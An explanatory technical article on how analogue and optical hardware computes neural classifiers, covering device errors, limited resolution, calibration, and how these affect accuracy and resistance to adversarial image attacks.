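# Robustness of neural classifiers that run on analogue and optical hardware

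## How physical hardware runs a classifier, and what robustness means

A neural classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example by labelling a photograph "cat" or "lorry". Inside it, layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Most of the arithmetic consists of weighted sums, in which a unit multiplies each incoming number by a stored weight and adds the products. A digital classifier computes these sums on ordinary processors, while a physical classifier uses an analogue device that produces each result as the strength of an electric current or a beam of light.

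Analogue and optical devices don't compute exactly. Their weights differ slightly from the intended values, their readings fluctuate, and their parts change with age. Engineers want to know how accurate a classifier remains despite these errors, and whether the errors make it easier or harder to fool on purpose.

Engineers accept the inexactness of physical hardware to save energy and time. A digital computer keeps its weights in memory and does its arithmetic elsewhere, so it must move every weight to the processor each time the network runs. Mehonic and Joksas (2023), in *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning*, note that memory on the processor chip can be more than 100 times as energy-efficient as memory off it, and that large networks do not fit on the chip. A physical classifier computes with the weights where they are stored, and it computes all the sums at once. According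 to Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, a memory array needs one step for a multiplication that takes a digital processor a number of operations proportional to the square of the matrix size. The savings matter most in the daily use of trained networks, which at scale can account for over 90% of total energy and cost, according to Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*.

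### Matrix-vector multiplication in four devices

Take a classifier with two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and two classes, A and B. Four weights turn the inputs into scores:

score A = 3·x₁ + 1·x₂ = 7
score B = −1·x₁ + 4·x₂ = 2

The classifier picks the class with the higher score, which is A. The weights form a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 4) and the inputs form a vector, so computing the scores is a matrix-vector multiplication. Real networks chain many much larger multiplications, with a nonlinear function between them.

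A crossbar computes a weighted sum using a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The current through a device equals voltage times conductance (Ohm's law), so if the voltage represents the input and the conductance represents the weight, the current represents their product. Currents that meet on a wire add up (Kirchhoff's law), so the total current represents the sum. Conductances cannot be negative, so designers store each weight as the difference between two of them. For example, if 10 microsiemens represents a weight of 1 and each pair is centred on 25 microsiemens, the weight 3 becomes the pair 40 and 10, and the weight 1 becomes 30 and 20. If 0.1 volts represents an input of 1, inputs of 2 and 1 are applied as 0.2 and 0.1 volts. They drive 11 microamps down the positive wire and 4 down the negative one, and the difference of 7 microamps represents a score of 7 for A.

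The largest physical classifier in the research on attacks so far runs on a chip of this type, an IBM chip that Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) used in *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*. The chip has 64 cores, each a grid of 256 by 256 cells with four phase-change memory (PCM) devices per cell, and holds about 4.19 million weights in total.

An interferometer mesh computes with light on a chip. Its building block, the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, mixes two incoming beams, delays the light in one of two arms (usually by heating that arm slightly) and mixes again. The delay sets how much light leaves by each exit. The block multiplies its two inputs by a 2 by 2 matrix, which must keep the total power constant and so amounts to a rotation. The matrix in the example also stretches its inputs, so a chip would rotate them in one interferometer, scale them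 separately, then rotate them again in a second. The scale factors are about 4.14 and 3.14. Attenuators can only dim light, so the chip would use 1 and 0.76, and electronics would multiply the result by 4.14 afterwards.

Larger matrices need a mesh of interferometers. *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026) points out that no single phase setting in a mesh corresponds to one entry of the matrix. One wrong setting therefore disturbs many weights, whereas a faulty crossbar cell disturbs only its own. Meshes also lose light. *Hardware-aware Lightweight Photonic Spiking Neural Network for Pattern Classification* (2025) describes a fabricated chip with a simplified 16 by 16 mesh and an insertion loss of about 13 decibels, so roughly a twentieth of the light comes out. According to *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*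 (2025), the loss grows exponentially with the depth of the mesh, although matrices above 100 by 100 are feasible with very low-loss parts.

A microring bank gives each input its own colour of light and sends all the colours down one shared channel. Tiny ring-shaped filters sit beside the channel, one per colour for each output. A ring diverts light whose wavelength fits a whole number of times around it. Slightly changing the ring's temperature shifts which wavelengths fit, and so controls how much of its colour is diverted and how much passes by. One light detector adds up the diverted light across all colours, another adds up the rest, and a circuit subtracts one total from the other. This allows weights from −1 to 1, so every weight in the example is divided by 4. For class A, the ring for x₁ sends 87.5% of that input's light to the first detector and 12.5% to the second, giving a net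 weight of 0.75. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists laboratory demonstrations of banks with four and eight channels.

A diffractive network has no wires or light channels between its layers. Laser light picks up the image at a first screen and spreads as it travels, so that each point on the next screen receives light from every pixel of the one before, and the waves add there. In *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) these networks appear as stacks of passive layers that compute as the light crosses them. Replacing the passive layers with spatial light modulators (SLMs) makes them reprogrammable, because each SLM pixel can dim or delay the light that strikes it. With two pixels and two detector regions, the light fields at the detectors are

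field A = h₁₁·t₁·x₁ + h₁₂·t₂·x₂
field B = h₂₁·t₁·x₁ + h₂₂·t₂·x₂

The t values are the pixel settings. The h values follow from the wavelength and the distances, so they hold only if every layer is exactly in its designed position. There are two adjustable numbers here for four weights, so designers stack several layers. A camera measures the brightness in each region, and the brightest region determines the class.

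### How far the hardware had come by late 2026

The optical devices remained mostly in laboratories. Brunner, Shastri and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics*, called the field a "primarily academic pursuit", and some companies have since turned to other uses of light. The American firm Lightmatter, in *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), describes its photonic processor as research for the future and says it is focusing for now on connecting chips. The products it unveiled in October 2026 were optical links (Lightmatter, 2026). Q.ANT is closer to selling a computing device. Peddie (2026), in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, reports that the company showed its photonic processor running a large language model together with an AMD graphics processor on 17 November 2026, and that commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027. The photonic processor handles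 only selected operations.

Memory arrays are also limited in size. The IBM chip holds 4.19 million weights, far fewer than the roughly 125 million in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, so Lammie and colleagues had to simulate that network.

The argument that this hardware saves energy also has weaknesses. The 16 by 16 mesh chip needs an estimated 2.28 watts just to hold its 152 phase shifters at their settings. For multilayer networks, Ulmann and colleagues warn that the converters between analogue and digital signals can use more energy and chip area than the analogue computation.

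### Why small errors die out in a digital circuit

Voltages in a digital chip fluctuate too, but the circuit compares each voltage with a threshold and treats it as either 0 or 1, as Deutsch (2020) explains in *Harnessing the Power of the Second Quantum Revolution*. Suppose 0 volts stands for 0, 1 volt stands for 1, and the threshold is half a volt. A 1 that arrives at 0.93 volts still counts as 1, and the next gate sends out a fresh signal at close to full strength, so the 0.07-volt error does not carry over to the next step. The answer is still exact after a billion such steps, provided that no disturbance pushes a voltage across the threshold.

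An analogue signal has no such step because every value is a legitimate one. If the current for class A should be 7 microamps but comes out at 7.3, the circuit cannot distinguish it from a correct 7.3, so it cannot restore the right value. In *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019) count the spread of each component's noise through the network among the most basic differences from digital circuits. Many designs, including IBM's chip, convert results to digital numbers along the way. This protects a result from then on, but the converter records 7.3, or the nearest level it has.

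Digital classifiers also make errors, because they round numbers. A network with 4-bit weights can be a percentage point or two less accurate than the original. But the rounding is the same on every copy of the chip and on nearly every run (some parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits). A physical classifier's errors vary between chips and between runs. Ulmann and colleagues stress that engineers cannot train a network once and copy its weights from one analogue chip to the next, because each chip distorts them differently.

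### Sorting the errors

In the notation of the small example, with W for the matrix of weights, Mannocci and colleagues' formula for a real crossbar reads

output = (W + δW)(x + δx) + δy

where δW is the error in the weights, δx the error in the inputs and δy the error in reading the result. Two questions sort these errors usefully. Does the error stay fixed from run to run, or does the device draw it afresh each time? And does its effect on the output depend on the input?

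The effect of a weight error depends on the input. Suppose the device stores a weight of 3 as 3.3. With inputs (2, 1), the score for A is 7.6 instead of 7. With inputs (0, 1), the score is correct because the faulty weight multiplies zero. A constant readout offset of 0.6 would add 0.6 to the score in both cases.

| | Same effect whatever the input | Effect depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed error | constant offset in a readout amplifier | conductance set to the wrong value; misaligned optical layer |
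| Random noise | electrical noise in an amplifier | flickering conductance; flickering laser |

Lammie and colleagues sort the errors of their PCM chip in nearly the same way. Programming noise, the inaccuracy in setting a conductance, occurs once and then persists. Read noise recurs with every multiplication. Even if the conductance fluctuates by the same amount for every input, the input voltage multiplies that fluctuation, so its effect on the output depends on the input. Semenova and colleagues call noise "additive" if it is independent of the signal and "multiplicative" if it grows in proportion to the signal.

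Drift doesn't fit neatly into either row. A PCM conductance changes slowly after programming, so drift behaves like a fixed error over one batch of images but not over a week.

### Noise tolerance and adversarial robustness

Noise tolerance is how well a classifier keeps its accuracy on ordinary inputs despite the device's own errors. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, Lammie and colleagues' original digital network classified 88.42% of the test images correctly. The version they retrained to tolerate hardware errors scored 84.31% on the PCM chip, a drop of 4.11 points that combines the effects of the retraining and the device.

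Adversarial robustness is how well accuracy holds up when somebody changes the input on purpose. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, chosen to make the classifier give the wrong answer while a person would still give the right one. Attackers usually keep this change within a limit, written ε. Most often ε caps the change to any single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Other attacks cap the overall length of the change or the number of pixels altered.

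A classifier can have one of these properties without the other, as the small example shows. A leads B by 4x₁ − 3x₂, which is 5. Suppose each input shifts up or down by 0.8. Only one of the four combinations, x₁ down and x₂ up, makes the lead negative, at −0.6. A random disturbance produces that combination one time in four, whereas an attacker will choose it every time.

The gap between the effects of coordinated and random changes widens as the input gets larger. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 numbers. If the lead depends equally strongly on all of them, a coordinated change moves it by 3,072 units, while random changes of the same size typically move it by about 55, the square root of 3,072. Deep networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide, but a classifier that tolerates a lot of random noise can still fail under a much smaller change chosen to mislead it.

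How well an attacker can choose inputs that fool a classifier depends on what they know about it. In a white-box attack, they know the network's weights and can calculate how each input number affects the output. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or build the attack on a similar network and hope it also works on the target. The term "white-box" is ambiguous for a physical classifier, because an attacker with the complete weight file still does not know the weights the device actually holds.

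Four attacks recur in the research on physical classifiers. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), used in the example, computes whether raising or lowering each input number would increase the classifier's error, then moves every number by ε in that direction in a single step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. After each one it pulls the result back inside the limit, which *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) writes, for a cap on each pixel, as

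xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇J))

with α for the step size, ∇J for the direction in which the error J grows fastest and Π for the pull back inside the limit.

The Square attack works without gradients, using only the classifier's output scores. It alters randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. OnePixel changes a single pixel. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as using differential evolution, a method that combines and selects candidate solutions, to find a pixel that is enough to flip the class.

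To compare attacks across devices with different accuracy, Lammie and colleagues use the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. If a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 images right and the attack makes it misclassify 340 of those, the rate is 40% and accuracy under attack is 51%. In tests on a digital network, they found that the rate barely depended on accuracy without an attack until that accuracy fell below 25%.

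On a noisy device, the measure makes a classifier look slightly less robust than it is. An image near the border between two classes may be classified correctly on one run and wrongly on the next without any attack, and the measure counts some of these errors as successful attacks. Lammie and colleagues repeated each evaluation on the chip ten times and reported the spread, and they interleaved the altered images with the originals so that drift would affect both alike.

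## Limited resolution: grey levels, conductance levels and converters

Even without noise or drift, a physical classifier would compute inexactly, because its inputs, weights and outputs can take only a limited number of values. A digital-to-analogue converter (DAC) turns each input into the nearest voltage it can produce. Each weight takes the nearest setting the hardware offers, such as a grey level on a spatial light modulator (SLM) or a conductance level in a crossbar. An analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) records each output as the nearest number on its scale.

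In the crossbar from the earlier example, 10 microsiemens represent a weight of 1. If each device has eight levels, 7 microsiemens apart, the weight 3 can't be stored as a pair of 40 and 10. The nearest levels are 42 and 7, which represent 3.5. The weight 1 should be stored as 30 and 20, but the nearest levels are 28 and 21, which represent 0.7. With inputs of 2 and 1, the score for A is 7.7 instead of 7, and an ADC with steps of 1 microamp records it as 8. The score for B is 2.1 instead of 2, and the ADC records it as 2. The classifier still picks A, and without noise the scores would have the same errors on every run.

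### The size of a rounding error

A converter with b bits has 2ᵇ levels. If they cover a range R, the step between neighbouring levels is about Δ = R/2ᵇ. A value that falls between two levels ends up wrong by anything from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. If every error in that interval is equally likely, the average squared error is Δ²/12, so the root-mean-square error is

Δ/√12 ≈ 0.29Δ

For conductance levels 7 microsiemens apart, this is about 2 microsiemens per device.

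To compare the error with the signal, engineers use a sine wave that fills the converter's whole range. Its root-mean-square value is 2ᵇΔ/(2√2). Dividing this by Δ/√12 gives 2ᵇ·√1.5, or in decibels

signal-to-noise ratio = 6.02b + 1.76 dB

Each extra bit halves the rounding error and adds about 6 decibels to the signal-to-noise ratio. A perfect converter reaches 49.9 decibels at 8 bits and 74.0 decibels at 12 bits.

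Real hardware adds noise and distortion to the rounding. Engineers measure the ratio of the signal to all of these together and run the formula backwards, which gives the effective number of bits:

effective bits = (measured ratio − 1.76)/6.02

A 12-bit converter that achieves only 50 decibels has about 8 effective bits, so it does no better than a perfect 8-bit one.

### Grey levels and lost light

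In a diffractive network most weights are phase delays, expressed as angles, with 360 degrees for a delay of one wavelength. If a screen offers N phases spread evenly around the circle, each pixel's phase is wrong by at most 180/N degrees. The waves from all the pixels add up at the target like arrows laid end to end, so errors in their directions shorten the total. Averaged over all possible errors, the total is multiplied by sin(π/N)/(π/N), written sinc(1/N). Brightness is proportional to the square of the wave's strength, so the share of the light that arrives where the designer intended is sinc²(1/N).

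| Phase levels | Step | Root-mean-square phase error | Light sent where intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 52° | 41% |
| 4 | 90° | 26° | 81% |
| 8 | 45° | 13° | 95% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 6.5° | 98.7% |
| 256 | 1.4° | 0.4° | over 99.9% |

Some of the remaining light can land on the detector regions of the wrong classes. For example, if a pattern is meant to steer a beam to one side, a two-level version sends 41% of the light to that side and 41% to the opposite side.

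Eight evenly spaced phase levels already lose little, and an ordinary SLM has 256 grey levels, but these may not span a full turn of phase. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-aware Differentiable Discrete Codesign for Diffractive Optical Neural Networks*, describe an SLM whose range is a full turn at 450 nanometres, about nine tenths of a turn at 532 nanometres and only about half a turn at 800 nanometres.

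The light lost to a short phase range can be estimated by assuming that the pattern needs all phases equally often and that each pixel takes the nearest one available. With a range of half a turn, half the pixels get almost exactly the right phase and the rest are wrong by up to 90 degrees. About 67% of the light then goes where intended, slightly less than with three levels spread evenly over the full turn (68%). At 532 nanometres, where the range is a tenth of a turn short, the loss is only about 0.3%.

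Uneven spacing also wastes levels. With eight levels, six between 0 and 50 degrees and the other two at 120 and 240, many pixels can't get close to the phase they need. The share falls to 76%, which is worse than with four evenly spaced levels. Real SLM levels are uneven, and changing a pixel's phase also changes its brightness, so a designer has to work from the screen's measured response.

### Why rounding blocks training

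During training, the program calculates how the classifier's error would change if a weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Rounding prevents this calculation from working. If a phase of 100 degrees rounds to 90, so does 101, and the output stays the same. The calculated slope is then zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the weight. At the exact point where the rounding switches to the next level, the output jumps and has no slope.

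The simplest method is to train with continuous values and round them at the end, but then the network never learns to compensate for the rounding. The straight-through estimator rounds when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradients. This approximation is reasonable for fine, even steps but poor for a few uneven levels.

Li and colleagues avoid rounding altogether and treat each pixel as a choice between the levels that exist. Their method uses a technique called Gumbel-Softmax:

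1. Each pixel gets a trainable probability for every level. A layer of 200 by 200 pixels with eight levels therefore has 320,000 trainable numbers.
2. The program takes the logarithm of each probability, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and picks the level with the highest total. Over many draws, this picks each level as often as its probability dictates.
3. It looks up the measured brightness and phase of the chosen level, simulates the light through all layers and compares the result with the correct answer.
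4. To compute the corrections, it replaces the hard choice with a blend in which level i has the share yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/τ), where π is the probability, g the random number and τ a setting called the temperature. The shares vary smoothly with the probabilities, so the slopes exist.
5. It lowers the temperature as training goes on.

Suppose that a pixel has three levels with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random numbers are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.2. Adding each random number to the natural logarithm of its probability gives −0.59, −0.30 and −1.81, so the pixel takes the middle level, which has the largest total. At a temperature of 1, the blend is 38%, 51% and 11%. At a temperature of 50, all three shares are close to a third, so the corrections are spread almost evenly across the levels and the pixel can still switch levels easily. Li and colleagues got the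 best results by lowering the temperature steadily from 50 to 1 over 100 passes through the training data.

In simulations using levels measured on a real SLM, Li and colleagues' networks correctly classified about 98% of handwritten digits (the MNIST test set) and 89% of clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST), whether the device had 8, 12 or 16 levels. Every rounding method they compared did worse. One method, which groups the trained weights and gives each group a shared value, reached 97% and 88%. Its accuracy fell by more than 27 percentage points when they matched its values to the real device, because some of the values were negative and the SLM has no negative levels.

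The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the competing method that rounds during training did so only once per pass through the data, instead of at every step, as is usual. The hardware evidence is also limited. Li and colleagues loaded the trained levels onto a three-layer optical system and found that the light patterns looked like the simulated ones, but they report no measured accuracy.

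Their simulations also show why detector resolution matters. When they moved 1% of the total score from the winning class to the other classes, a one-layer network's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 39.8%, while a five-layer network's stayed at 97.9%. Many of the one-layer network's correct answers had margins so small that a low-resolution camera could miss them.

### A network with two levels

Shao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *1-bit Quantized On-chip Hybrid Diffraction Neural Network*, used 1-bit quantization, the coarsest rounding possible. Light passes through a phase layer, spreads, and then meets an amplitude layer that holds a separate pattern for each class. The network predicts the class whose pattern lets the most light through.

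Shao and colleagues built two versions of their classifier. The version with SLMs, which did not use 1-bit weights, classified 96.39% of handwritten digits correctly in simulation and 89% in the experiment. They attribute the gap mainly to the laser light, which was uneven and not perfectly parallel. The 1-bit version is a chip whose phase layer has only the values 0 and 180 degrees and whose amplitude layer either passes light or blocks it. It had to classify only four digits instead of the full set, and reached 95.43% in simulation but 73.88% when measured.

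The simulation of the chip already included the two-level rounding, so something else must have caused the loss of 21.6 points. Shao and colleagues list an offset of about 1 micrometre between layers, a 12-bit camera, and an etching depth of 244 nanometres instead of 251. The offset is the most convincing of these, since it is a fifth of the width of a 5-micrometre cell. The etching error turns a 180-degree step into a 175-degree one, which misdirects only about 0.2% of the light. A 12-bit camera has 4,096 grey levels, so its rounding should matter only if the image is very dim.

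The two-level design may still be partly responsible. Shao and colleagues concede that it left less room for manufacturing error, and they expect that more phase and amplitude steps would raise the share of working chips.

### How many bits the hardware achieves

Converters in working devices are often much more precise than the analogue computation between them. *LightMat-HP* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an optical multiplier with 14-bit DACs and 12-bit ADCs. In tests on random pairs of whole numbers, it was accurate only for numbers of up to about 5 bits. The average error was 0.61 for 3-bit numbers, whose largest product is 49, and 172 for 7-bit numbers, whose largest product is 16,129. Both errors are about 1% of the largest product, so finer inputs did not reduce the error relative to full scale, and the converters' extra bits mostly recorded noise and distortion.

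Calçado, Turitsyn and Manuylovich (2026), in *Small-scale photonic Kolmogorov-Arnold networks using standard telecom nonlinear modules*, saw the same pattern in a simulated optical classifier with two inputs. Cutting the input converters from 12 bits to 4 didn't change accuracy, which stayed at about 94% in low noise and 86.8% in heavy noise. Coarser levels don't filter out noise, either. In the simulations of *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), an 8-bit version of a small image classifier had higher peak accuracy and tolerated more noise than the 4-bit version.

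The best recent optical figure comes from Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*. After calibrating all 256 weights of a 16 by 16 chip, they measured 8.2 effective bits over 1.28 million multiplications. Sums of 256 products, which the chip computed in pieces, reached 9.87 bits. A sum can be more precise than its parts because positive and negative errors partly cancel, but the figure also depends on how the error is scaled. Ren and colleagues divide it by the largest sum the weights allow. If the products have random signs, a typical sum of 256 is only about a sixteenth of that maximum, so precision relative to a typical sum is roughly four bits lower. The loss was modest on a real task, where a small language model that sorts news articles scored 90.5% on the chip and 93.0% on a digital computer.

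Other optical devices are less precise. *LightIN* (2026) reports just over 6.2 bits for a programmable mesh. In *Light-Bound Transformers*, Chen, Najafi and colleagues (2026) fabricated microrings that support 4 bits, and their 8-bit and 32-bit results are projections. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) measured an average output error of 19.4%, which fell to 10.9% when they averaged four readings. Their processor still classified 98.1% of MNIST digits correctly in the averaged mode, and 72.0% of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 pictures.

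These numbers are hard to compare because bits can be counted in different ways. *Inverse-designed meta processing units for multi-task near-field photonic computing* (2026) converts a simulated matrix's relative error of 2.24% into 5.48 bits, the number of times 1 must be halved to reach 0.0224. By the same rule, Meyer and colleagues' measured outputs have between 2.4 and 3.2 bits.

Memory devices show a similar gap between the best case and a working array. *Two‐Dimensional Flash Memory* (2026), a review, describes a flash device with 2,249 distinguishable conductance levels, or more than 11 bits, even at 85 °C. But an array needs levels that every device can reach. *A Reconfigurable Memristor-Based Computing-in-Memory Circuit for Content-Addressable Memory in Sensor Systems* (2025) reports eight levels, or 3 bits, across 50 memristors (devices whose resistance depends on past voltages).

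More levels help only while the rounding error is large compared with the error in setting a level. *A memristor-based energy-efficient compressed sensing accelerator with hardware–software co-optimization for edge computing* (2025) reports ten measured levels between 2 and 20 microsiemens and a typical programming error of 0.5 microsiemens. If the levels are evenly spaced, the rounding error is 0.58 microsiemens and the combined error is 0.76. Halving the spacing would reduce the combined error to 0.58, but halving it again would reduce it only to 0.52.

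Designers can get more bits of precision from coarse hardware by splitting each number into short pieces, multiplying the pieces separately and adding the weighted results digitally. Gong and colleagues used this method to get the error of weighted sums below 1%. However, Mannocci and colleagues explain that reassembling the result also multiplies the noise in the leading pieces. Splitting a 16-bit number into single bits can increase the noise 65,535-fold. Using two 8-bit pieces reduces that factor more than two hundredfold, but requires hardware that can handle 8 bits.

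### Digital networks with few bits, and attacks on them

Digital rounding is the same on every copy of a chip, so engineers can measure its effect once and rely on the result. Moving a network to other hardware and software can still change some answers. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, tested 8-bit networks that classify brain signals, first in simulation and then on a small Nvidia computer whose software kept some operations at 32 bits. The two versions gave the same answer 95 to 98% of the time, and their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

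Rounding can protect a network against adversarial inputs by removing changes smaller than half a step, but it can also magnify such changes. With steps of 1, an attacker who pushes a value from 2.45 to 2.55 changes the rounded value from 2 to 3, so a change of 0.1 becomes a change of 1. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) found that low-precision networks were easier to fool and attributed this to magnification that builds up from layer to layer. *RobustMQ* (2023) found the opposite for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, which became more robust as the number of bits fell.

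Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, traced the disagreement to differences in training. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers using PGD with ε set to 8/255 of the brightness range. Networks with ordinary training classified almost no attacked images correctly at any precision. Adversarial training (training on attacked images) helped, but the effect of the bit width depended on how they combined this training with the rounding. The table gives accuracy under attack.

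| Training route | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch at low precision | 45.8% | 46.5% | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial training first, rounding afterwards | 47.8% | 47.7% | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| Ordinary training first, then adversarial training at low precision | 50.3% | 37.1% | 36.9% | 41.3% |
| Low-precision network learns from a robust one | 45.1% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 47.9% |

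Robustness falls slightly with fewer bits in one row, rises slightly in another, and peaks at 6 bits in the last. The 4-bit network that scored 50.3% was less accurate on ordinary images than its 32-bit counterpart, at 65.0% against 70.7%. *ODG-Q* (2022) had already found a similar turning point, with the benefit of its robust training method growing as precision fell from 32 bits to 4, then shrinking from 4 bits to 1. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports similarly mixed results for language models that write code, where rounding to 8 or 4 bits often made models more robust but the effect varied between model families.

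Some of the apparent protection is only a failure of the attack. The flat steps that block training also block an attacker, who needs the same slopes to find a harmful change. In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested 8-bit networks for microcontrollers, which had seemed robust. In earlier tests by other researchers, one form of the Square attack had cut a 32-bit CIFAR-10 network to 6.1% accuracy, while its 8-bit version stayed at 82.3%. Huckelberry and colleagues sent 50,000 images to the 8-bit network, trained a full-precision copy on its outputs, and ran PGD on the copy. The resulting images cut the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The same procedure cut the 32-bit network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, so the 8-bit network no longer had an advantage.

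Rehman and Shafique reached the same result with a different method, attacking a simulated 8-bit network that passed gradients through its rounding step. Under attack, one of their brain-signal classifiers kept 22.8% accuracy at 32 bits and 22.5 to 22.6% at 8 bits. Attacks built on the 32-bit version did more than 99% as much damage to the 8-bit version as attacks built on the 8-bit version itself, so an attacker who has the full-precision network gains almost nothing from access to the 8-bit one.

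## Nonlinear response curves and errors in the device model

Rounding a weight to the nearest available level helps only if engineers know which weight each level produces. Doubling a pixel's grey level doesn't double its phase delay, and doubling the voltage across a memory device can more than double the current. Engineers therefore need the device's response curve, which gives the weight each control setting produces, and they read it backwards to find the setting for the weight they want.

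A nonlinear response curve does no harm if the designer knows its shape. A designer who assumes that 256 grey levels cover 360 degrees evenly will send level 128 to get 180 degrees. If the screen actually produces 150 degrees at that level, the pixel is 30 degrees off on every run. Calibration can remove this fixed error by measuring the curve and storing it as a lookup table, which lists the measured angle for each level. The program then uses the level listed for 180 degrees, say 149, and only the rounding error remains.

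Calibration is harder when a device's response also depends on the state of neighbouring devices, as it does to some extent in all three kinds of hardware discussed here.

### Liquid-crystal screens

Each pixel of a liquid-crystal SLM holds a layer of rod-shaped molecules that tilt when a voltage is applied, which changes how much the layer delays the light. In the inexpensive twisted-nematic type, the layer also rotates the light's polarisation, the direction in which its field vibrates. A polariser behind the screen blocks more or less of the light depending on this rotation, so one grey level sets both the brightness and the phase. The designer can choose among 256 pairs of brightness and phase but can't set the two separately.

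Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Physics-aware Complex-valued Adversarial Machine Learning in Reconfigurable Diffractive All-optical Neural Network*, built a classifier from four of these screens. A green laser (532 nanometres) lights the first screen, which shows the input image. The other three screens are the layers of the network, and a camera records the result. The screens are 27.94 centimetres apart, with the camera the same distance behind the last, and their pixels are 36 micrometres wide. Polarisers make the first screen change mainly the light's brightness, and it passes about 1,000 times as much light at level 255 as at level 0. The layer screens mainly change the light's phase but also dim it moderately.

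Chen and colleagues measured a brightness curve by recording the transmitted light at each grey level and taking the square root to get the wave's strength. They measured a phase curve by sending the laser through two narrow slits. The screen stayed at level 0 behind one slit and stepped from 0 to 255 behind the other. The two beams made stripes on the camera, and the stripes moved sideways by one spacing for every 360 degrees of delay.

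This method did not work for the first screen, which changes brightness too strongly. They estimated its phase difference between levels 0 and 255 by comparing simulated and recorded light patterns. Any value from about 108 to 180 degrees fitted, so they chose 180. They found that the network's patterns were not sensitive to this choice. They then trained the network on the measured curves, using the Gumbel-Softmax method from the last section.

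### A diffraction model that failed

The program must also calculate how light spreads between the screens. Light that lands a distance x to the side travels slightly farther, and in the Fresnel approximation this delays its phase by πx²/(λz), where λ is the wavelength and z the distance between screens. Chen and colleagues' first program computed the delay once per pixel, as if it were the same across the whole pixel. Training appeared to succeed, and in simulation, the light from a handwritten 1 gathered into a clear spot. On the real system, the same grey levels produced a random pattern.

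The system's dimensions help to explain the failure. When light of wavelength λ travels a distance z forward and x sideways, its delay varies across a pixel of width p by a fraction px/(λz) of a full turn. In this system the fraction reaches 1 when x is about 4.1 millimetres, or 115 pixels. Light that travels that far sideways leaves the two edges of its pixel a full turn apart, so it nearly cancels out, but the program counted it at full strength. Chen and colleagues also blame the edges of the simulated area. Their fast calculation treats the area as repeating endlessly, so light that leaves on one side comes back on the other.

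Their second program used the same formula for the delay but added it up over the full width of each pixel. For the grey levels that had failed, it predicted a blur with no clear spot. When they trained with this program, the simulated and measured patterns matched. The original training had therefore found settings that worked only because of the first simulation's error. They also had to add an 80-pixel margin around the 100 by 100 image area on each layer screen to catch light spreading from its edges.

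The finished network classified three handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, both in calculation and when measured on the device. (The digits are 0, 1 and 7 in the text but 1, 2 and 7 in the figure caption.) This is a very small task. Guessing would score 33%, the images are pure black and white, and Li and colleagues' simulated networks reached about 98% on all ten digits. The calculated and measured accuracies can also match despite errors in the light pattern, if those errors are too small to change which region is brightest.

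### Why one curve per screen is not enough

Chen and colleagues measured a separate curve for each screen but assumed that all pixels on a screen share it. *Impact of aberrations in SLM-based far-field holography* (2026) makes the same common simplification, fitting one ten-term polynomial to a whole screen. Manufacturers usually supply a lookup table that makes phase increase linearly with grey level, and users can adjust it for other wavelengths.

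Real pixels differ in their response curves, however. *Comprehensive model and performance optimization of phase-only spatial light modulators* (2020) lets the parameters of the curve vary across the screen, including the grey level that produces a full turn of phase. Schroff, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid stochastic spatial light modulator calibration and pixel crosstalk optimisation*, also measured a phase offset that varies across the screen because the screen's surface is not flat and the laser beam is distorted. A separate table or offset for each pixel can correct both errors.

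A lookup table that corrects each pixel separately cannot remove crosstalk, because the error also depends on the settings of neighbouring pixels. In a liquid-crystal device, the electric field of one pixel leaks into its neighbours and tilts their molecules. If one pixel is set to a phase of 350 degrees and the next to 10, the phases differ by only 20 degrees, since phase repeats every 360. But their voltages are far apart, so the crystal between them passes through every phase from 350 down to 10, including 180. The error grows as pixels shrink and is largest for patterns with abrupt jumps.

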